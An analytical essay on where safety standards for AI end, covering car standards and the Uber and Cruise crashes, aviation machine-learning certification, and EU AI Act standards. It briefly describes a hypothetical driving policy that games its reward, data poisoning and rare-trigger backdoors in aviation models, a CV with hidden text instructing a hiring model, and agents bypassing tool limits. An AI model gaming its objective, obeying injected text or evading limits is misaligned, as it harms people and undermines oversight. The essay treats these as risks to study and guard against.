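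Uber was responsible for other causes of the crash. Less than five months earlier, it had cut the operators in each car from two to one. Its test unit had no standalone safety division and no formal safety plan. ISO 26262 includes requirements for safety management, so the standards have some bearing on the missing plan. But they address managing particular technical hazards, and none of the four scope clauses covers how many people a company puts in a test car.

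On an ordinary reading, all four standards exclude a developmental system in a modified test car on a public road, whatever the cause of the failure, because they cover only systems in series production vehicles. ISO 21448 mentions long-term vehicle testing, but as a way to gather evidence about a product. ISO also published the first version of ISO 21448 the year after Herzberg's death, and added all levels of driving automation only in 2022. The sorting above treats the standards as if they had applied, and it hides the exclusion of test cars because every technical cause in Tempe has a standard that appears to fit it.

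A public authority could have owned the risk instead. After the crash, the board recommended that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle regulator, require companies to submit a safety self-assessment before testing on public roads, and set up a process to evaluate the assessments. NHTSA (2020) repeats both recommendations in its reply. Together, they asked the regulator to meet the third condition of the ownership test by demanding evidence, which it had not been doing.

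### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. Fortune (2024) reported that the car then misclassified the collision as a side impact and pulled over with the woman trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

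Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its conduct and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors from Exponent's report: the car failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of it had hit her, and miscalculated its own position.

Most of this falls under ISO 21448, which by then existed in its current form. Losing track of a person under the car is a performance insufficiency. The pull-over was a safety measure. ISO 21448 uses the term "minimal risk condition" for the state a vehicle should reach to reduce risk when it cannot complete its trip, and stopping at the side of the road is usually safer than stopping in the middle. However, a specification that sends the car there without first checking that nobody is underneath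 is incomplete. The error about position is harder to classify. It would come under ISO 26262 if a sensor had failed, and under ISO 21448 if the method of working out the position was too weak.

There is no sign that the boundary between the two standards did any harm here. An engineer investigating the error would have had to settle the question either way, and both standards apply to the same manufacturer. Cruise's cars also carried passengers commercially, so the limit to series production was less of an obstacle than in Tempe, although a fleet with frequent software changes fits the phrase "series production" loosely.

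None of the four covered what happened next. Cruise initially told some regulators that its car had stopped after hitting the woman, but did not disclose that it had then dragged her. On 24 October the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. According to Cruise, the department cited this omission as one of its reasons. Senior managers lost their jobs, and Cruise later cut 24% of its workforce.

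ISO 21448's clause on the operation phase covers monitoring vehicles in use and resolving the safety problems that emerge. Candour towards a regulator is a matter for law. In California the risk had an owner, because the department issued the permits, could withdraw them and demanded an account of the crash. Although that account was incomplete, the department took the cars off the road within about three weeks. Arizona had no comparable check in 2018. For the worst organisational failures in both cases, whether a permit authority existed mattered more than how any scope clause was worded.

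### A badly specified objective

Neither accident involved a driving system pursuing the wrong goal, but one could. Suppose a company trains a motorway driving policy by rewarding progress and penalising collisions and hard braking by the policy's own car. The policy learns to cut into small gaps because other drivers brake to let it in. It makes excellent progress without braking hard or hitting anything, but eventually two cars behind it collide.

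ISO 21448 defines a driving policy as the strategy and rules that determine which actions are acceptable at the vehicle level. There is a good case that the policy here has an insufficiency of specification. The company specified what its own car must avoid but omitted the braking it forces on other vehicles, and the standard's definition of the insufficiency expressly covers incomplete specifications. A note extends the term to requirements derived from the specification, whatever the organisation calls them, and a training objective could well be such a requirement. The standard's introduction also lists unexpected behaviour from a decision-making algorithm among the causes of hazards. Dense traffic would be the triggering condition.

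Alternatively, the written specification may have been sufficient, and the car may have departed from it. Suppose the company's requirements document stated that the car must not force others to brake sharply, but the engineers left this out of the reward because they had no convenient way to measure it. This resembles a systematic fault under ISO 26262, which deals with deviations from the intended function, but the software contains no bug in the usual sense and the policy does what training rewarded. It is also hard to call this a performance insufficiency, which means a limit on technical capability, because the policy is, if anything, too capable.

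I find the first reading more plausible than a strict reader of the word "specification" would, because a reward function is how the engineers told the system what to do. The drafters anticipated this sort of overlap and acknowledge that functional insufficiencies could be interpreted as systematic faults, but they reply that the measures against the two differ. If the first reading is right, the hazard is in scope, but it is unclear whether the prescribed work would find it.

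ISO 21448 might not catch driving behaviour that leads to a collision two cars back. It suggests acceptance criteria taken from traffic statistics, such as one accident per set number of kilometres, but the company may never count that collision. The standard's evaluation of known and unknown scenarios would catch the behaviour only if someone thought to record what happens behind the car. Specific guidance on objectives is limited. A draft of ISO/PAS 8800 that ISO prepared in August 2024 has about a page under the heading "Alignment of intention", in an annex on development measures. The annex is informative, so it contains no requirements.

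### Koopman's wider definition of vehicle safety

Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon engineer and leading contributor to UL 4600, an American standard for driverless vehicles, argues that the problem starts with the definition of safety. The established standards treat safety as the reduction of risk from identified hazards. They were developed around cars with human drivers, who dealt with whatever the engineers had not foreseen, obeyed the law, noticed when conditions were too bad to continue and made way for fire engines. Without a driver, these tasks still need doing, but a standard on malfunctions or sensor limits has no obvious place for them.

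Koopman would therefore count a vehicle as safe only if it stays within a limit on overall risk and also meets other constraints, including legal and ethical ones. A robotaxi fleet might cause fewer deaths per mile than human drivers but kill more pedestrians, and Koopman would not accept the lower overall death rate as proof of safety. On this view, the motorway policy is unsafe if it habitually forces other drivers to brake, and nobody needs to decide whether the fault lies in the specification, the reward or the software.

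The usual defence of sorting by cause is practical. Estimating hardware failure rates and searching for confusing traffic scenes require different methods, and a specialist in one may be of little use for the other. A definition that includes ethics also requires someone to decide which ethical constraints apply, and a standards committee has no special claim to do that. ISO 21448 is less narrow here than Koopman's criticism might suggest, since it defines unreasonable risk by reference to "valid societal moral concepts". A company could already use that phrase to reject a fleet that shifts danger onto pedestrians, but it could also set its acceptance criterion at total accidents per kilometre without considering who was hurt.

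## Boundaries by technique and criticality: aviation

California could take Cruise's cars off the road because the state had issued their permits. Civil aviation relies on prior approval throughout. New aircraft designs need certificates, maintenance organisations need approvals, and pilots and air traffic controllers need licences.

The car standards sort hazards by cause, while aviation's draft standard for AI sets its scope by how developers trained the model and how severe the effects of a failure would be.

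### Assurance levels

An assurance level specifies how rigorously a system must be developed, based on how bad the effects of a failure would be. Airborne systems have five levels. They run from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety, according to a glossary by The Air Current, an aviation news service. Levels B, C and D correspond to failures that engineers class as hazardous, major and minor.

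Engineers start with a functional hazard assessment, which lists each function on the aircraft and what would happen if it failed or malfunctioned. The effects can range from a passenger's annoyance at a broken reading light to the possible death of everyone on board if the flight controls fail. The severity of these effects sets a level, which determines how much work the developers must do. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, has 71 objectives at level A and 26 at level D.

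Ground software for air traffic management has similar scales, one from AL 1 to AL 6 and another from SWAL 1 to SWAL 4. Level 1 is the strictest on both. AL 3 corresponds roughly to level C for airborne software.

The level required for a failure of a given severity can depend on the type of aircraft. According to EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025*, a catastrophic failure requires level A in a large passenger aircraft but may require only level C in many light aircraft. A rule that admits AI up to level C therefore bars it from systems whose failure would be catastrophic in an airliner, but may allow it in systems whose failure would be just as catastrophic in a light aircraft.

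The usual methods also assume that people wrote the software. Engineers trace each piece of code back to a requirement and check that their tests have exercised all of it. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* why neither step works for a neural network. Its numerical weights do not correspond to individual requirements, and every input activates all of its neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage. Under EASA's alternative, "learning assurance", engineers look for errors in the training data and process, and for evidence that the model performs well on data not used in training.

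### What the first issue of ED-324 leaves out

SAE's committee G-34 and EUROCAE's WG-114 have worked since 2019 on a standard for machine learning in aviation, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, sets out the limits of the first issue.

The standard will apply to airborne and ground systems, and to aircraft with or without a crew. The model must be non-adaptive, meaning that it stops learning before it enters service. It must also be trained by supervised learning, in which each training example comes with the right answer, such as a photograph with the runway outlined. The development assurance level (DAL) can be no higher than C for airborne systems, and the limits for ground systems are AL 3 and SWAL 2. If the functional hazard assessment results in a higher level, the applicant cannot use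 the standard.

The first two conditions are separate. A model that learned to taxi in a simulator through reinforcement learning, by trial and error from rewards, would be out of scope even if its developers froze it before delivery. An aircraft equivalent of the motorway policy that learned to cut into small gaps would also be excluded. Supervised learning can go wrong too, when the labels are poor or don't capture what the developers want, but a reward leaves the model much more freedom in how it scores well.

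The committee's reasons are more general. It wants to avoid the risks of novelty, and it works by consensus, with regulators taking part. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that its members have not agreed on initial guidance for levels A and B.

The first issue also leaves out information security and human factors, the study of how people work with equipment. These exclusions apply to subjects rather than products, so a product can be in scope even if nobody has dealt with either subject. For example, a supervised model at level C qualifies even if nobody has asked how an attacker might corrupt its training data or whether pilots will notice its mistakes.

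The draft does cover one interface that separate standards could easily have missed, between the powerful computers used to train a model and the much smaller ones that run it in the aircraft. Moving the model from one to the other can change its behaviour. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that testing individual pieces of hardware and software cannot show whether the installed model still matches the trained one. The draft requires engineers to check this after integration.

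### A publication date that keeps moving

SAE's first ballot on the draft closed in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE opened a 45-day consultation that August, when the committee still aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's annual report later gave a target of the third quarter of 2026. EUROCAE's web page for the group, *Artificial Intelligence*, now lists ED-324 as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026.

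A second issue of ED-324 is to cover more techniques, including reinforcement learning, but it has no date. EUROCAE plans a report on reinforcement learning and the gaps in ED-324 by 30 June 2027. That report can establish what a standard would need to add, so requirements are likely to come much later.

Separate reports on human factors and information security are due on the same day as the standard, ED-324. Their titles describe them as assessments of "concerns", and they carry EUROCAE's prefix for reports, ER, rather than its prefix for standards, ED. Even if they are published on time, an applicant who follows ED-324 will probably have no new requirements to meet on either subject.

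### EASA's own limits

EASA sets its own limits on the AI it will accept, and these differ slightly from those in the draft standard. It sorts AI by how people and the system divide authority. At Level 1, the system assists and a person decides and acts. At Level 2, the system can choose and carry out actions, but a person oversees and can override it. At Level 3, the system has full authority, and the person monitors it remotely or is absent.

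Issue 02 of EASA's Concept Paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, covered Levels 1 and 2. It dealt mainly with supervised learning, added initial objectives for unsupervised learning (where the examples have no labels), and left reinforcement learning to the next update. The document was not binding, but applicants could learn from it what to expect.

EASA would initially not accept supervised learning at DAL A or B, SWAL 1 or 2, or AL 1 to 3. It would accept unsupervised learning only at DAL D, SWAL 4 or AL 5. Its reasons included limited operating experience and the fact that nobody yet had a way to meet some of the harder objectives at the highest levels.

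For ground systems, EASA's limits are tighter than those in the draft standard ED-324. A supplier of air traffic software at SWAL 2 could follow ED-324 in full and still be outside what EASA said it would accept. EASA's limit takes precedence because following a standard does not oblige an authority to approve anything.

On 10 November 2025, EASA began to turn this guidance into rules with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. EASA presents it as a response to the EU AI Act, whose Article 108 deals with aviation. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and supervised and unsupervised learning, and leaves reinforcement learning and knowledge-based, hybrid and generative systems for later. EASA planned a second notice in 2026 to apply the framework to particular parts of aviation. In September, *EASA Prepares for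 More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) described the agency as still moving towards such requirements.

The November proposal refers to the draft of ED-324, so a delay to the standard also affects the rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA's main concern about ED-324 was whether it would be ready in time. If the rules come before the standard, applicants will know what they have to show but will lack an agreed method for showing it.

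EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper on 3 June 2026, adding reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems that reason from explicit rules and knowledge) and Level 3. EASA (2026) invited comments until 12 August. EASA had promised to cover reinforcement learning and has now done so, about 27 months after Issue 02, though so far only in a consultation draft.

Other boundaries may also be changing. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal essay on the draft's opening chapters, reports that EASA treats artificial general intelligence as beyond what it can currently certify but brings large language models into scope. It also describes a proposal to lower the required assurance level by one step where an AI system makes operations safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic failures. In Issue 02, EASA had ruled out any such reduction for items within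 the AI part of a system.

Issue 02 also deferred the question of accountability at Level 3, where the system has full authority. EASA considered that accountability at Levels 1 and 2 would work as it does today, because a person keeps oversight, but wrote that future guidance would need to consider how full system authority affects accountability. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) suggested that regulators ask applicants who remains responsible for a decision under advanced automation. The question is sensible, but regulators also need to know which answers to reject.

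### The FAA and a cruise-level adviser

The FAA started from individual products. When an applicant proposes something the existing rules do not clearly address, the FAA can use an issue paper to record the problem and the agreed way of showing compliance.

Bezzecchi and colleagues describe how this worked for Collins Aerospace, an American avionics company that employs one of them. Collins wanted to replace a slow conventional calculation with a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude. It chose this function partly because the risk was low. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, and the function is at level D.

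Collins sent the FAA test results and descriptions of the network, its intended operating conditions, and its training data and process. The two sides agreed on what evidence would show compliance and recorded this in an approved issue paper. The network had to meet the normal level of assurance even though it was only one component of a larger system.

The case shows that a company can get a method for certifying machine learning accepted without waiting for ED-324. It is weak evidence that the same could be done for more critical systems, because a poor recommendation from this adviser would usually just waste some fuel, and both the pilot and air traffic control can reject it.

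According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA also thinks the draft standard, ED-324, puts too much weight on how developers build a model and too little on testing the model they install. It expects evidence on the finished model's precision and expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in input, and its behaviour outside the conditions it was designed for, among other things. A company that follows the European guidance closely may still have more to do for American approval.

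### When an exclusion withholds permission

Suppose a manufacturer wants to use reinforcement learning to control an airliner's flaps. ED-324 offers no method for certifying it, so the manufacturer has to convince EASA or the FAA some other way. Until it succeeds, no airline can fly passengers with the system. The authority is responsible for the safety of the design and can refuse the certificate, so the risk has an owner even though the standard excludes it.

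The same exclusion has a different effect where companies can sell products without prior approval. In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles, so a gap in ISO's standards does not by itself keep a driving policy off the road. Most frontier AI models need no prior approval either. In aviation, a deferral means that companies don't get permission until someone has a convincing method, and it does not necessarily leave the risk without an owner.

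The authority, rather than the standards committee, withholds permission. It can also accept a technique before the relevant standard exists, as the FAA's agreement with Collins shows. A committee that excludes reinforcement learning removes an easy route to approval, and the applicant has to pay for a harder one.

Deferral mostly harms manufacturers and people who might have benefited from the deferred systems. Bezzecchi and colleagues, two of whom work for helicopter makers, mention systems that could find casualties in poor conditions or detect obstacles a pilot has missed. A long deferral could keep such systems out of use even where they would save lives. But people can see this harm and complain about it, and manufacturers have every reason to.

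The argument is much stronger for excluded techniques than for excluded subjects. An authority reviewing an application for a reinforcement-learning system can see at once that ED-324 does not apply. But an application for a supervised model with poisoned training data may have all its ED-324 paperwork in order, so the authority may not notice the problem.

### The warning about deliberate attack

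American manufacturers saw this problem with security early. In February 2024, the Aerospace Industries Association's *Considering Security of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Essential in Aviation* warned that the standards under development protected against unintentional errors but not intentional ones. It came from a subcommittee with members from GE Aerospace, Boeing, Honeywell and Northrop Grumman.

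They described several kinds of attack. In data poisoning, an attacker alters the examples a model learns from, perhaps by adding doctored pictures so that a runway detector overlooks runways with a certain pattern of lights. A subtler version only biases the output. An attacker might also extract a copy of the model to influence later training, or create conditions in which the aircraft's software bypasses the model.

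Aviation already had security standards for aircraft, DO-326A and DO-356A, with graded security levels similar to the DALs. The association thought they might help protect the AI software on board but were not enough. An attacker could compromise the training data or the computers used for training months before the software is installed. Leaving AI security to these standards would therefore cover only part of the problem.

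The association wanted the first issue of ED-324 to cover security. It argued that without guidance, applicants might be unable to show that their systems were secure, and that authorities could not approve a system without such evidence. The manufacturers were worried about being unable to sell their products as well as about attacks.

They did not get what they asked for. The European working group approved a security subgroup in July 2025, 17 months after the warning and three months after SAE's first ballot closed. In August, according to SAE International and EUROCAE, the subgroup was still writing its charter and planned to begin with a gap analysis. The first issue was to go ahead without the subgroup's work.

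European applicants have to answer to their regulator about attacks, even without an agreed industry method. EASA included security objectives for machine learning in Issue 02 and treats a security assessment as a prerequisite for any system that uses AI. In the United States, the FAA was already imposing special conditions on aircraft security in 2024 and preparing formal rules, but the association noted that the FAA's draft AI roadmap did not specifically address cybersecurity. Whether anyone there asks about poisoned data may depend on which engineers are assigned to a project.

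### Ground tools, training environments and licensed work

Prior approval helps only with things that need approval, or that an authority examines alongside things that do. The Aerospace Industries Association pointed to several areas where it is doubtful that either condition is met.

One gap is the security of software on the ground, for which the association found no standard equivalent to those for aircraft. European rules known as Part-IS require aviation organisations to manage information security, but the industry standards being prepared to support them would not cover the development of individual applications.

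Maintenance tools are a harder case. Suppose an airline uses a model to decide which aircraft to inspect first for corrosion. The model runs in an office, not on the aircraft, but if it repeatedly delays inspecting corroded aircraft, the metal continues to weaken. The airline might even use reinforcement learning, since a limit on certified airborne systems does not cover scheduling software.

EASA proposes a reasonable test for such tools. If someone fully and independently checks the output, the tool may not need qualification, meaning formal evidence that it can be trusted for the task. If people rely on the output without such a check, the tool should have qualification in proportion to the risk. In the corrosion example, the check is incomplete. A mechanic inspects every aircraft the model selects, but nobody looks at the aircraft whose inspections it has put off, which is where its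 dangerous mistakes would be.

The training environment raises a similar problem. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that EASA wants developers to identify the hardware and software they use for training, but to qualify them only if they claim credit for them in certification. EASA would rather developers relied on the training environment as little as possible and proved the safety of the frozen model. This works well for ordinary mistakes, which tests on independent data have a fair chance of finding, but less well against an attacker who has trained the model to misbehave only on one rare pattern, which the test data are unlikely to contain.

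The aircraft manufacturer is responsible for the security of its own operations, but a company that labels its images may hold no aviation approval. The manufacturer then has to obtain the evidence by contract, and an authority will see it only on request.

Licensed work is perhaps the least obvious gap. Many aviation jobs have no certified software to replace, because assurance comes from training and licensing the people who do them. For example, an air traffic controller listens as a pilot repeats an instruction and notices if the altitude is wrong, a skill the controller's licence covers. A model that takes over this check has no licence, and rules written for radios and displays may not test how well it catches errors.

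The association asked for guidance on such cases, including those where no one has ever certified the process itself. The terms of reference for EASA's AI rulemaking list the regulations on aircrew and controller licensing alongside those on ground equipment and aerodromes, so one project covers both people and equipment. Someone still has to decide, task by task, which set of rules applies when software takes over part of a licensed job.

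### The 737 MAX and the assumed pilot

The history of the Boeing 737 MAX suggests that human factors are no easier to leave out than security, even though no attacker is involved. Two of these airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both crashes involved the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software with no machine learning that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high relative to the airflow. In each case a single sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

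In its safety assessment, Boeing had classed an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as major and assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the problem and follow a known procedure. The NTSB found in its safety recommendations of September 2019 that Boeing had tested this in a simulator by reproducing the unwanted movement but not the sensor failure behind it, so the tests left out the other warnings that such a failure would set off. The crews in both accidents faced several warnings at once and did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

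The board recommended that the FAA require manufacturers to consider how all the possible alerts would affect pilots' responses. A month later, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, urged the FAA to bring human factors into the whole certification process and employ more specialists in the field. It also found that the certification documents did not present MCAS as a complete and integrated function.

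The FAA had met all three conditions of the ownership test. But the assessment contained an assumption about people that nobody had tested under realistic conditions, and prior approval was not enough to correct it.

The same weakness could affect the boundary of ED-324. A major failure normally means level C, the highest level the first issue allows for airborne systems. Suppose a model uses a camera to guide pilots to the runway and sometimes places the runway too far to the left. The engineers class this failure as major because they expect the pilot to notice and abort the landing. If a tired crew at night would not notice in time, the failure is hazardous or worse, and the model is outside the scope. The engineers cannot apply the limit correctly without the human-factors work that the first issue leaves out.

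The draft leaves the hazard assessment to aviation's existing safety process, so the missing work could be done there. EUROCAE's working group on aircraft systems, WG-63, is preparing a report called "Human Considerations for Functional Hazard Assessments", but EUROCAE's annual report gives no publication date for it. In the meantime, authorities can follow EASA's advice to ask whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. EASA also warns that simply placing a person "in the loop" is not enough.

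## Standards limited to technical questions: ISO/IEC and the European standards

The first issue of ED-324 leaves out human factors, but engineers cannot apply its limits without making assumptions about pilots. General AI standards have a similar difficulty with values, because their committees usually treat the work as technical and leave ethical and political questions to others. A company that uses AI to choose between job applicants must still answer those questions, even if no standard tells it how.

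### What "technical" can mean

Some standards are technical in the sense that they prescribe a process but no particular result. One example is EN 18286, the European standard on quality management under the EU AI Act. The scope clause in the October 2025 draft covers the "definition, implementation, maintenance and improvement of a quality management system". A company needs procedures for testing its AI systems and records showing that it follows them, but the clause does not cover the systems' error rates.

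Other standards give a method for reducing a risk but leave others to decide how much risk is acceptable. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which advises committees on how to write about safety, defines tolerable risk as the level people accept in a given context, based on society's current values. It gives no figure, since the acceptable level differs between products such as chainsaws and cots. The draft of EN 18286 likewise defines risk control as keeping risks within "specified levels", without identifying who specifies them.

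This works well if another body sets the level. Goodman (2023), in *Thinking Outside the Technical Standardisation Box*, gives the example of toys. EU law limits how much of certain hazardous chemicals may pass from a toy's material to a child, and the harmonised standard EN 71-3 explains how to check that a toy stays within the limit. Because the legislature has already made the political choice of where to set the limit, the standards committee only has to deal with the chemistry.

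A standard can also be technical because it leaves out rights, politics and social effects. ISO/IEC TR 24027, a report on bias in AI, comes close to being technical in this sense. According to Roberts and Ziosi, it treats bias as a special case of an accuracy problem and does not deal directly with fairness. If a hiring manager preferred men, a model could predict very accurately which applicants the manager would have hired and still be unfair to women.

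Calling a standard "technical" reveals little about what it excludes. EN 18286, for example, prescribes a process, but its draft requires companies to use that process to protect health, safety and fundamental rights.

### Whose risk the company manages

ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and those objectives are the organisation's. Ziosi and colleagues point out that the effect can be an opportunity as well as a loss. Guide 51 uses the product-safety definition, which is based on harm. Ziosi and colleagues follow Guide 51 on the substance of frontier AI safety because they want to put protecting human life first.

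The choice of definition also affects what counts as dealing with a risk. Under ISO 31000, a company can "treat" a risk by accepting it or by transferring it, for example by buying insurance. Guide 51 uses the term "risk reduction", which requires the harm to become less likely or less severe. Insurance does not meet that requirement, because it may pay for an injured worker's treatment but does not make the machine safer.

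ISO's main AI standards follow the approach of ISO 31000. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) describes ISO/IEC 23894 as adapting ISO 31000 to AI. ISO/IEC 42001 builds similar risk management into a wider system of policies, responsibilities and reviews, with 38 controls under nine objectives. Dhiman observes that ISO/IEC 42001 governs an organisation's processes and leaves the definition of unacceptable risk to context, contract or law.

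ISO/IEC 42001 also requires an impact assessment where an AI system could greatly affect individuals, groups or society. A company that follows the standard should therefore find out whom its system might harm, but it still has to decide how much harm is acceptable.

EN 18286 focuses on the people affected. The October 2025 draft, which CEN circulated for public comment, defines harm as injury or damage to health, interference with fundamental rights, or damage to property or the environment, and a note adds that harm can be psychological, societal or economic. It defines "quality" as fulfilling regulatory requirements, and contrasts this with ISO 9001, the general quality standard, where quality also includes what customers expect.

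### A profitable and unfair hiring model

A hypothetical retailer receives 1,000 applications a year from men and 1,000 from women, and the two groups are equally well qualified. It built a model that shortlists 300 of the men and 210 of the women. The model saves €400,000 a year in recruiters' time. The retailer's lawyers estimate a 5% chance each year of losing a discrimination case, which would cost €1 million.

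A manager who applies ISO 31000 begins with the retailer's objectives, which are to fill posts quickly and cheaply. The expected legal cost is 5% of €1 million, or €50,000 a year, well below the saving. The retailer could insure against the claim and record the risk as treated. ISO 31000 also allows the retailer to make fair treatment one of its objectives, in which case the shortfall in women would count as a risk in its own right, but it leaves that choice to the retailer.

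Guide 51 is little help here, though it looks more protective. It defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A woman who misses an interview has usually suffered none of these, so a strict reader would find no safety risk.

Under the draft of EN 18286, discrimination interferes with a fundamental right and is therefore a harm. If the model had shortlisted women at the same rate as men, 90 more women a year would have reached the next stage. This calculation includes neither the €400,000 nor the insurance policy. To reduce the risk, the retailer would have to change the model, change how recruiters use it or stop using it.

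The draft also lists factors for judging the severity of a risk to rights, including how many people it affects, whether they are under 18 and whether anyone can repair the harm. It expressly does not require a numerical measure of severity, so two conscientious companies could agree that 90 women lose out each year but disagree about whether a remaining shortfall of ten would be acceptable.

### How a company sets the boundary of its own certificate

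A company's certificate may not cover a risk even when the standard does. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to determine the boundaries of its AI management system, and the certificate applies only within them. The standard shares much of its wording with ISO's other management standards, and the draft of EN 18286 reproduces some of it. Under this shared wording, if an organisation is part of a larger entity, "organization" means only the part within the scope, and "top management" means only the people who run that part.

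A retailer might use AI in its customer chat, stock forecasts and hiring. It could limit its AI management system to the chat team and have a certification body audit only that. The auditors would have no reason to look at the hiring model, and the head of human resources would not count as "top management" in the audit. If it passes, the retailer can truthfully announce that it holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. These certificates typically last three years, with a surveillance audit each year.

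There are legitimate reasons for this. A company new to the standard may want to start with one team, and a certificate for an organisation's processes may stay useful longer than one for a model. Experts told Roberts and Ziosi that language models change so often that a model's certificate could soon lose its value. The company must consider the requirements of interested parties when it sets the boundary, so an auditor can question an odd choice. The certificate states its scope, which a careful business customer will read but a job applicant is unlikely to see.

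The certification body therefore fails the ownership test for the hiring model, because nobody has put it in charge of that model. Its power over the chat team is also limited, because it can withhold a certificate but cannot order the retailer to switch anything off.

A company that follows EN 18286 also sets a scope. Under the draft, the provider must list the AI systems its quality management covers, but it must also take its legal obligations into account. A provider is a company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and then sells it or puts it into use. The retailer is therefore a provider even though it built the model only for its own use. The AI Act generally treats AI for hiring as high-risk, so if the retailer left the model off its list, it would have a high-risk system with no documented quality management.

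### The European standards in late 2026

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced in July that the first standard in support of the AI Act was out. According to Digital Policy Alert (2026), the standards bodies adopted it on 12 July, and the European Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that, before citing such a standard, the Commission reviews whether it accurately reflects the law.

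*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) maps the programme using the working documents of January 2026. The seven main standards are listed below. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft.

| Standard | Topic | Article of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | 17 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | 10 |
| prEN 18283 | Management of bias | 10 |
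| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | 12–14 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | 15 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 |

EN 18286 depends heavily on the other standards. Its October 2025 draft took its definitions of harm, risk and severity from prEN 18228, then still a working draft. The legal presumption is also limited, because the European Commission's request for the standards described it as applying to Articles 9 to 15, whereas EN 18286 mainly supports Article 17. A provider that follows EN 18286 can show that it manages quality systematically, but it needs other standards, or its own evidence, to show that a hiring model is accurate, secure and free of unlawful bias.

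The other six have taken longer. The Commission's research centre, the JRC, wrote in 2024 that committees had often struggled to agree on new projects and their scope, causing delays. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted what their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) called an exceptional package of measures. Nannini and colleagues report that six of the most delayed drafts can now go straight to publication after a positive vote at the public enquiry stage, with a target of the fourth quarter of 2026. This saves months but removes a later vote at which national members could have objected.

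The scope of prEN 18229-1 seems to have narrowed. In January, it covered logging, transparency and human oversight, but the title of the July draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), mentions only logging. If the contents have narrowed with the title, another standard needs to cover transparency and oversight. Until one does, a provider must work out for itself how to show that a recruiter can understand and overrule the hiring model.

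CEN and CENELEC could have relied more on international standards. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2024) reported that JTC 21 had declined to develop two key standards for the AI Act jointly with ISO and IEC. Roberts and Ziosi write that the Europeans will adopt some ISO/IEC standards directly, but that others were inadequate for explaining the Act's requirements. One likely reason, as the retailer's case suggests, is that a standard built around a company's objectives is a poor way to show that the company respects applicants' rights.

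### Overlapping standards on AI security

Security has the opposite problem, because several documents cover nearly the same ground. ISO/IEC 27090 gives guidance on security threats to AI systems. EN 304 223 (prEN 304 223 in draft), from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. The European draft prEN 18282 covers the cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems under the AI Act.

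Suppose an applicant hides white text in a CV instructing the retailer's model to rank the CV first. This kind of manipulation falls within the subject of all three documents, but they differ in legal effect. ISO/IEC 27090 makes recommendations. EN 304 223 contains requirements, but it is an ETSI standard, and the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the AI Act standards. Only prEN 18282 is on course to give a presumption of conformity. A company that has already followed ETSI's requirements may have done most of the work but still need to document it again.

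The ISO/IEC rules against duplicate work do not bind ETSI, so nobody was obliged to prevent the overlap. Such overlap is mainly a nuisance, but it can hide a gap if each committee assumes another has dealt with an awkward subject.

AI agents could be such a subject. Nannini and colleagues argue that limits on the tools an agent may use should sit outside the language model, where the model cannot bypass them. They expect any cybersecurity standard under the Act to cover such limits. But the main surveys of attacks on agents appeared too late for the drafting of prEN 18282, and the working documents did not yet reflect them. It is also unclear how far a security standard would apply if an agent opened confidential files on its own initiative, without an attacker.

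### Functional safety and AI

Functional safety standards avoid value judgments by starting from a danger that someone has already agreed to prevent. IEC 61508, the general standard behind ISO 26262, gives each safety function a safety integrity level from 1 to 4, depending on how much the function must reduce the risk. Engineers can calculate the required reduction only once they know what risk is tolerable, and IEC 61508, much like Guide 51, leaves that decision to society.

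The software part of IEC 61508's 2010 edition lists AI for correcting faults as "not recommended" at safety integrity levels 2 to 4. Engineers may still use the technique at those levels, but they have to explain why. The edition predates most of modern machine learning and offers little other guidance on using neural networks.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, grew out of the project on functional safety and AI that SC 42 approved in 2020. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology with existing functional-safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, which are available, and no known set of methods is sufficient for Class III. As a Technical Report, TR 5469 contains no requirements. The ISO/IEC TS 22440 series continues the work, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples.

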